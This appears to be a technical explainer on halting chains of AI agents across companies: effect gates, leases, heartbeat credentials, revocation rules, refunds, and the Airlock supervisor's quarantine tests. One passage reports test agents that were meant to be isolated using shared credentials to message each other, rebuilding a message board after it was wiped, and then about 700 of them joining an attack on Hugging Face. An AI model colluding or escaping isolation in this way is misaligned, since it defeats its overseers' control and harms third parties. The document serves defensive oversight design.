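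Suppose `charge_card` asks the gate before its three-second wait. The gate releases the charge at 0 seconds, the stop arrives at 1 second and the bank takes the money at 3. Asking just before contacting the bank shortens the delay between release and payment but can't remove it, because the bank needs time to process the request. Khan accepts that the gate can't stop a payment it has already released. That payment still breaks the cancellation rule above, because it takes effect after the person has seen a stop. To keep the rule, the harness would have to wait for the result of every released effect before confirming the stop, or report which ones were still pending.

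In the tests, the gate blocked every violation Khan had measured, on all six frameworks. CrewAI's caller still had to wait past its deadline, but the late effect no longer happened. The same gate worked with Temporal.

### What Khan verified

Khan checked the gate's decision logic, which chooses between releasing, holding and refusing, with a program called TLC. It tried every possible order of requests for up to four runs with three effects each, about 75 million distinct states, and found no violation. A mathematical proof extended the result to any number of runs and effects. Both checks apply to a simplified model of the gate, so Khan also ran about 12 million random operations through the model and the real program, and their results always matched. Another tool explored how two threads could interleave in the real code.

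This work found two faults that ordinary testing had missed, and Khan fixed both. One let the gate release the same effect twice. The other let a late rejection mark an effect as rejected after the gate had released it. The checks are good evidence about a small piece of logic, but Khan doesn't claim to have proved that the running program matches the model. The checks also don't cover the network, the operating system, or the code that runs copies of the gate on several machines.

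### What the gate costs

To measure the delay, Khan ran 20 customer-service conversations from the benchmark with the gate and 20 without it. The gate released all 20 changes that the agent made, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3 to each change. The conversations lasted more than half a minute. The test approved every change immediately, so the measured delay excludes the time a person would take to decide.

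A gate that keeps its records only in memory loses its cancellations if it crashes, and a leftover thread could then charge the card. Khan's gate can save each decision to disk before it responds, and in this mode its cancellations survived a forced restart. The median delay rose to between 7 and 11 milliseconds on a workstation, still short compared with a card payment. The more serious drawback is that tools must not act when they can't reach the gate, so a gate outage stops every booking.

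### The condition that no effect may bypass the gate

The gate can stop only tools that check it before acting. The code for this check is 22 lines of Python, but Khan says the real work of installing the gate is finding every tool with an outside effect. If a developer misses one, that tool keeps acting after a stop and nobody sees an error.

Khan therefore tested ways for the operating system to enforce the condition. On Linux, a company can confine the tools so that they can reach only the gate's network address. If someone forgets to connect a tool to the gate, its first attempt fails with a network error, which a developer will notice. A confined tool can't contact the bank either, so a working system would presumably need a program outside the confinement to make the calls that the gate approves. Tools that act through shared files need separate restrictions.

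### When the effect belongs to another company's agent

In the Lisbon trip, company B can put a gate in front of everything its software sends out, including the message that opens the hotel task. Once the gate releases that message, the charge happens in company C's software, where company B's gate and network rules don't apply. The condition can hold inside each company, but company B can't enforce it for company C.

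The simplest arrangement is for company C to run its own gate. Its harness could use the A2A task ID as the run ID, so that a `CancelTask` request immediately cancels the run at the gate. This would be much better than the weak `cancel` methods described earlier, because the gate would block further card payments even if the agent's code or model kept running. It still depends on company B sending the cancel request. Company B also has to trust that the gate exists and that every payment goes through it, since neither protocol has a standard way to declare this, and company B couldn't verify a declaration from company C alone.

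All three companies could instead share one gate. The delay would probably be tolerable. When Khan ran three copies of the gate with a simulated network delay of 10 milliseconds per round trip, a single client waited a median of 21.5 milliseconds. But each company would have to disclose its actions to whoever ran the gate, and an outage there would stop all of them. Khan's design also assumes that the software submitting effects is honest, so a company that wanted to keep a sale could bypass the gate.

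The person has another option for payments, because every agent's charges go through the card issuer. If the assistant uses a separate virtual card for each trip, it can close the card when the person says stop, and later charges should fail whatever company C's software does. A charge the issuer has already authorised may still go through. Nothing similar exists for an e-mail, or for a room the hotel holds without payment.

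### Refunds and other compensating actions

A gate can't reverse what the agents did before the stop, such as buying the flights. That takes a new action, called a compensating action. *AtomicFaaS* (2026), a paper about programs that run on demand in the cloud, explains why this differs from a true undo. The airline controls its own records, so the caller can't restore them and can only request a second operation that offsets the first. Until that operation runs, everyone else still sees the original booking. Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, can't be compensated for.

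For the Lisbon trip, the possibilities might look like this:

| What the agents did | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved 480 euros on the card without collecting it | release the reservation | the money stays unavailable for some days |
| Collected 480 euros for the hotel | ask for a refund | the whole charge, if the rate is non-refundable |
| Bought the flights | cancel them with the airline | a fee, or a credit instead of money |
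| E-mailed the conference organiser | send a correction | both e-mails |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions before the work starts into those an agent can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group. This sorting is also a good way to decide where a chain should pause and ask. For example, a person who approves only the non-refundable hotel bookings has fewer questions to answer and loses less if they stop the work late.

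The usual method for organising compensation is the saga, which database researchers developed in the 1980s. A developer splits a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the job fails, the software runs the compensating steps for everything that finished, in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied this method to groups of agents. It saves the inputs and outputs of every step, so compensation is still possible when the agent that did the original work is no longer available, as is often the case after a stop.

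The clean-up must also cancel the right booking. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises *SagaLLM* for using a language model to work out what information each compensating call needs, because a model can hallucinate it. For a refund, the harness can take the booking reference from its own log of tool calls and use the model only where the hotel's terms need interpreting.

### Permission and timing for the clean-up

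A refund is itself an outside effect, so Khan's gate will block it if the booking agent submits it under the cancelled run. The forwarding procedure from the earlier section also blocks it, because that procedure opens no new tasks once the person has said stop. The clean-up therefore needs its own run. *Agent libOS* (2026) also requires separate authorisation for any compensation. Here, the permission could cover only refunds for the receipts on the stopped trip's list, so that the agent can't use it to rebook. Each refund should have a fixed key so that the gate rejects repeated requests.

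A charge can go through just after the clean-up has checked for charges, so the harness should check again once every task has ended, and once more later for any task it can't confirm has ended. It shouldn't delay all refunds until then, though. If the airline allows free cancellation for only another ten minutes, the harness should cancel the flights first, even if the saga would use a different order.

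Little research covers this situation. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. It found none that scored how well an agent reversed its tools' external effects after its authority had lapsed, which is close to what a stop requires.

### What MCP and A2A leave out

Neither protocol offers rollback. In MCP, a refund has to be a separate tool, which exists only if the server's developer wrote one. In A2A, the client has to open a new task that refers to the old one and ask for the refund in natural language, and the agent may reject the request. If the companies agree on fixed fields for progress reports, as suggested earlier, they could also put the refund terms and the deadline for free cancellation on each receipt.

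*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes a more ambitious solution. Banks, airlines and other outside systems would accept an ID for the whole task, pass it on to any system they call and be able to reverse everything done under that ID. The paper leaves open whether a protocol could carry such an ID across arbitrary agents and services. It also raises the possibility of provisional changes that cancel themselves after a set time.

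Hotels already offer something similar when they hold a room without payment. If the booking agent only held the room and delayed payment until the person had confirmed the whole trip, a stop before then would leave no hotel charge to refund. The hold would lapse even if every agent in the chain had crashed.

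## Stopping a group of agents from outside

The forwarding procedure needs working software at every company in the chain, and an effect gate protects only the company that runs it. If the travel agent at company B crashes before it passes on the person's stop request, the booking agent at company C keeps looking for hotels. The stop can still take effect if the booking agent needs something from outside to continue, such as a permission that somebody has to keep renewing, a credential that its tools check, or a supervising program that delivers its messages and carries out its actions. Any of these can end the work without the booking agent's help, provided that a program the agent doesn't control refuses to act for it.

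### Permission that runs out

A lease is permission to work that expires at a set time unless someone renews it. Suppose company B gives the booking agent a 60-second lease and renews it every 20 seconds while the trip is still planned. If the person cancels, or company B's servers fail, the renewals stop and the booking agent's permission expires within a minute. This works even when a broken connection would block a cancel request, because no message has to reach company C.

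The booking agent's harness could ignore a lapsed lease, so the tools that cause outside effects have to check the lease. The payment tool, for example, would refuse any charge after the lease ends. An MCP task's lifetime can't serve as a lease, because the work may continue after that lifetime ends. In A2A, the companies would have to define a lease themselves as an extension.

### How long an orphan can live

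Suppose the booking agent hires a payment agent at company D, so that three agents now work below the assistant. Every lease lasts 60 seconds, and each agent keeps renewing its child's lease until its own has lapsed. The assistant renews the travel agent's lease for the last time at 0 seconds:

1. The travel agent's lease ends at 60 seconds. Just before that, the travel agent gives the booking agent another 60 seconds.
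2. The booking agent's lease therefore ends at almost 120 seconds. Just before that, it gives the payment agent another 60 seconds.
3. The payment agent's lease ends at almost 180 seconds.

The payment agent can charge the card nearly three minutes after the last renewal from the top, even if every agent respects its own lease. A chain of n agents can run for up to n times the length of one lease after that renewal, so a chain of ten with one-minute leases can run for up to ten minutes.

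The delay disappears if no child's lease may outlast its parent's. When the travel agent renews the booking agent at 59 seconds, it can then grant only the one second it has left:

| Agent | Lease ends if every renewal grants 60 seconds | Lease ends if the parent's lease is the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | 60 s | 60 s |
| Booking agent | almost 120 s | 60 s |
| Payment agent | almost 180 s | 60 s |

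These figures are calculated, not measured. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* builds the limit into every delegated permission, and a child's permission may expire earlier than its parent's but never later. Work that takes hours requires a series of renewals, each recorded in a log.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) has the same rule for time and a similar one for money, where the children's budgets together can't exceed what the parent has left. A travel agent with 700 euros remaining could authorise one hotel booking of 480 euros but not two at once. Together, the rules limit how long an orphan can run and how much it can spend.

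The limit is accurate only if the companies' clocks agree. If company D's clock is five seconds slow, the payment agent runs five seconds too long. Sending the time remaining instead, as gRPC does with deadlines, avoids this problem but extends the limit by the message's transit time at each hop.

### Why short leases can stop healthy work

If an agent can't grant its child a longer lease than it has left itself, leases can get shorter at each level. Suppose every agent renews its child's lease every 20 seconds, on its own schedule. The assistant resets the travel agent's lease to 60 seconds each time, so the travel agent always has at least 40 seconds left. The booking agent then receives at least 40 seconds and may be down to 20 when its next renewal comes. The payment agent may receive only 20 seconds, so its lease could run out just as the next renewal is due. A fourth agent, below the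 payment agent, would sometimes lose its lease even though nobody had cancelled anything.

To avoid this, the renewal interval multiplied by the number of levels must be shorter than the lease. With 60-second leases, a chain ten levels deep needs renewals more often than every six seconds. Agents can relax this limit by passing on each renewal as soon as it arrives, so that the only delay at each level is transit time.

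Leases also stop agents when the network fails. If company A's connection fails for two minutes, every agent below it halts. That does little harm during a hotel search, which can start again, but more if the flights are booked and the hotel isn't. Lease lengths can therefore reasonably differ between tools. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* recommends short grants and a live check at the moment of use for high-risk actions. It also recommends that each delegation record the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect, because a disconnected task may not receive one straight away.

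### Revoked credentials

An agent usually proves its permission with an access token, a string that a tool checks before acting. OAuth, a token standard that many web services use, includes a request to revoke a token. But a tool that checks tokens without contacting the issuer may accept a revoked token until it expires, typically after 15 to 60 minutes. Revocation also covers only the token named in the request. Zhu and Wang point out that the agent may already have used that token to create another one, or to queue a job that won't check the token again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a fresh authorisation check at every privileged action, especially after a delay, retry or handoff. This check would catch the queued job.

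Halting running agents also doesn't withdraw access from agents that start later. *Airlock* recounts a case from July 2026, citing reports published that August by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages. The experiments were halted and the repository wiped, but within two days newly started agents had built another message board. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

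Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes credentials that stop working when the parent agent stops. If the travel agent launched helpers of its own, the scheme would work like this:

1. The travel agent derives each helper's signing key from its own keys and issues a credential tied to a separate key that it uses only for heartbeats.
2. Every 10 seconds, it signs a short message containing the current time period. This is the heartbeat.
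3. To use a tool, a helper signs a random number from the tool together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The tool checks both signatures and the age of the heartbeat, using a public key it stored earlier and its own clock.

When somebody shuts down the travel agent, the heartbeats stop and the last one soon becomes too old, so nobody has to find the helpers or contact the tools. With a 10-second interval, a helper can keep using its credential for at most 40 seconds, compared with an hour for the OAuth token that Deochake uses as a baseline.

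To check an ordinary lease, a tool usually has to ask a coordinating server, but a heartbeat is a signed message that any tool with the right key can check itself. As before, longer chains are a problem, because a fresh heartbeat from one agent doesn't show whether that agent's own parent is still active. The bound covers grandchildren only if an agent whose parent has gone silent can no longer vouch for its children. Deochake reports that a shutdown passed through 49 agents on four levels within the predicted time. In tests with agents running on GPT-4o-mini, the scheme slowed tool calls by 0.71%.

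The guarantee holds only if the clocks agree closely and the parent's heartbeat key sits in protected hardware, because a thief who copied the key could keep producing heartbeats. Somebody also has to notice when a parent misbehaves and shut it down, because it will keep vouching for its helpers as long as it runs. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) extends this kind of cascade to agents that replace or copy themselves, and protects against an old permission returning when an agent goes back to an earlier saved state.

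### Which agents should lose their permission

Shared work complicates revocation, just as it complicates cancellation. Suppose a price-checking agent at company D works for both the travel agent and a tour operator at another company, and only the travel agent withdraws its request.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for such cases. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow, starting from roots, the parties whose authority everyone accepts. An agent has authority as long as at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. Withdrawing a delegation should then remove authority from this set of agents:

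agents reachable from a root before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

The difference is empty for the price checker because the tour operator's path still reaches it. An agent that only the travel agent had hired has no remaining path, so it loses its authority.

Simpler rules revoke too much or too little. If software revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation, it also cuts off the price checker. If it revokes only agents inside its own company, it misses those that depend on the delegation but run elsewhere.

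When two withdrawals arrive at the same moment, the software has to remove both arrows before it recalculates. Suppose the travel agent and the tour operator both withdraw, and the software processes each request separately. Each calculation still counts the other delegation, so the price checker keeps its authority although no valid path to it remains.

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 runs of LangGraph workflows, covering 25 combinations of workflow and input. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority, so shared agents like the price checker were common in the workflows they chose. In 320 cases, revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would have cut off a shared agent that still had valid authority. Their rule avoided this in all 320. The replay compared rules for choosing which agents to revoke, but didn't deliver any revocations to live agents.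 Their rule assumes that one source of authority is enough, so it doesn't fit a payment that needs approval from two people.

### Retiring a permission, then fencing it off

Even the right list of agents doesn't catch work they have already queued. Zhu and Wang deal with this by separating two actions that sound like one. In the Lisbon trip, the person's permission would carry the epoch number described earlier, say 1:

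1. When the person says stop, a central record retires permission 1. From then on, no agent can use it to issue, pass on or enlarge a permission.
2. Every place where effects land, such as the payment tool, receives notice of this and sets up a fence that refuses anything relying on permission 1.
3. The payment tool lists every charge it accepted before the fence was in place, with a receipt for each.

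A charge that the booking agent has already queued can still go through between the first two steps. If the record retires the permission at 14:05:00 and the payment tool sets up its fence at 14:05:03, a charge at 14:05:02 succeeds and appears in the list of receipts.

Zhu and Wang tested the fence separately in five of their local test cases. In each, a worker process scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancel request and then sent the effect anyway. With only the cancel request, the effect went through in both runs. It also went through in the single run that retired the permission without a fence. In both runs that retired the permission and used a fence, the receiving program refused the effect. The sample is tiny, but the order of events was the same each time, so the fence is a convincing explanation for the difference.

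Somebody who can reach the payment tool has to install a fence. If company D is offline, nobody can confirm the stop there, so a lease that the tool checks is a useful backup because it expires without anyone sending a message.

### A supervisor that holds messages and actions

Besides refusing credentials, a supervising program can hold one message or pause one task while the rest continue. *Airlock* describes such a supervisor, with a system called EdgeCitadel running under it. EdgeCitadel has a local program on each machine, the site daemon, which controls messages and devices as well as the start of child tasks. The agents never hold the credentials for the message system or the devices, so they have to ask the daemon to send a message or switch on a lamp, and it can refuse whatever the model produces.

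EdgeCitadel arranges tasks in a delegation tree. A child task gets only the permissions that its parent has and that the administrator's policy allows for that agent. Each branch has a lease, a deadline and a quota, and the daemon terminates tasks that exceed them.

The tree doesn't show how information spreads. Suppose the travel agent saves the wrong conference dates in a shared file, and a restaurant agent it never hired reads the file. Cancelling the travel agent and its children wouldn't stop the restaurant agent. Each daemon therefore logs every message, read and action that passes through it, and a central coordinator joins the logs into a record of which agent read what. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the coordinator marks the agents that read it, then the agents that later read their output, and so on.

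The record overcounts because the daemon assumes that an agent used all of its inputs unless the agent declares which ones it used. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, the coordinator marked 11 of 22 message-board entries as affected because of three pieces of text written from an out-of-date version.

### Choosing what to hold

The coordinator can respond to an alert with a full quarantine or an optimized cut. A full quarantine pauses every affected task, blocks its outgoing actions and holds the effects it has scheduled. An optimized cut looks for the least disruptive set of holds that prevents the affected agents from causing effects an operator has marked as protected. If the only protected effect is operating a lamp, the cut may withdraw an assistant's permission to operate it but let the assistant go on answering questions.

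The calculation resembles choosing which roads to close so that no route connects two towns, while disrupting as little traffic as possible. Each hold is weighted by an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt, and it counts only if it can arrive in time. By default, the coordinator allows 450 milliseconds for planning and delivery, so it won't rely on a new hold to prevent an action due in 300 milliseconds. The general problem is computationally hard, but the holds that EdgeCitadel normally uses fit inside one another in a way that makes it easy, and solving it took about 0.03 milliseconds.

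Agents keep working while the coordinator decides what to hold. If the planned holds might arrive too late, the coordinator first freezes more than it needs to. It releases the extra holds only after every machine has confirmed all its holds and the coordinator has read the machines' logs up to that point. In the main tests, it reached this confirmed state in a median of 0.18 seconds.

In a smart-home test, a planning agent put a wrong entry in a device schedule, and a home assistant read it. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. After the alert, the assistant sent 13 wrong lamp commands per run with no intervention, and still sent 13 when the planner's output was blocked. Blocking all device commands prevented the wrong ones but also shut down an unrelated automation. Both of *Airlock*'s policies prevented every wrong command and left the automation running. However,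 the optimized cut let the assistant keep answering from the corrupted schedule because its replies weren't marked as protected, which led to about 33 affected answers per run.

### Comparison with A2A's and LangGraph's own controls

*Airlock*'s comparison with the controls built into A2A and LangGraph, mentioned earlier, used workflows with seven agents on three sites. In most runs, an agent produced bad content that other agents read. In a smaller set, affected agents also took undeclared actions and started extra tasks. A run counted as clean if no affected action reached a protected target after the alert. The last column gives the median share of healthy work at risk that finished without anyone having to redo it:

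| Control | Clean, bad content | Clean, undeclared actions | Healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all tasks | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | no single figure |
| LangGraph, go back to a saved state | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
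| *Airlock*, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| *Airlock*, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 of the 42 runs because other agents had already read its output and acted on it. Cancelling every task prevented this but kept none of the healthy work. Returning to a saved state in LangGraph eventually completed the healthy work, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions.

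The experiment tests how bad data spreads, not whether agents forward a stop, so 12 of 42 isn't a success rate for `CancelTask`. When a person calls off the whole trip, they want every task to end, and keeping none of the work is correct. The comparison matters more for a partial stop, such as "those dates are wrong, so stop whatever used them".

The record of who read what seems to account for most of the improvement. *Airlock* includes a test of a simpler version that held the affected outputs and scheduled effects without pausing any agents. It was clean in all 54 runs of the main comparison and kept a median of 94% of the work, with about a quarter as many control messages as the optimized cut. The optimized cut and full quarantine didn't differ significantly in how much work they kept in that comparison. When affected agents kept starting new tasks, the optimized cut kept all the healthy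 work in 10 runs, while full quarantine kept 54%.

### Tests with language models

The controlled comparisons used deterministic workers, programs that follow a fixed plan, so they don't show how a language model reacts to being held. A separate experiment used real models and real lamps. Agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and the researchers corrupted one booking as an agent read it. The researchers ran 161 trials with six set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller models that ran locally.

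In every run with a corrupted booking, the model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the agents then changed lamps and posted announcements for the wrong booking. With either full quarantine or the optimized cut, no wrong action took effect after the alert. When the fault reached the planner at the top, full quarantine stopped the user's assistant from answering any of its six questions. The optimized cut let it answer five correctly, and the sixth concerned the corrupted room. The researchers compared the home-automation system's own history with their logs and found that none of the 704 lamp commands the supervisor held back had changed a lamp.

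### Where the supervisor fell short

In the main tests, the alert identified the faulty output, but a person watching a chain of agents may not be able to identify it. When the alert identified only a later symptom, *Airlock*'s controls started from that symptom, and 27 of 36 runs were clean. The controls failed in all nine runs of a workflow in which the original fault had also reached other branches. The built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults that broke a permission or resource limit, but wrong conference dates don't break either kind of limit.

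Size was a bigger problem. In 22 runs with 63 agents, the coordinator never reached the confirmed state, and only one run was clean. The agents produced log entries faster than the coordinator's single process could read them, so entries typically arrived 52 to 91 seconds late, after many of the actions had happened. The coordinator still reported these cases as undetermined and released no holds early. The paper puts the prototype's limit at roughly ten agents on three machines and suggests splitting the log-reading among several coordinators.

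The supervision also slows each handoff, which took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 over A2A. Total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's because the agents' own work took much longer than the handoffs. The delay would be more noticeable for agents that exchange many short messages.

Finally, the guarantees hold only if actions pass through the daemons and agents don't try to evade them. One company could impose these conditions on its own agents. For the Lisbon trip, companies A, B and C would all have to run the daemon and open their logs to one coordinator, which raises the same objection as a shared gate. With a lease, company B would only have to send an end time with its request, and company C's payment tool would only have to check that time before each charge.
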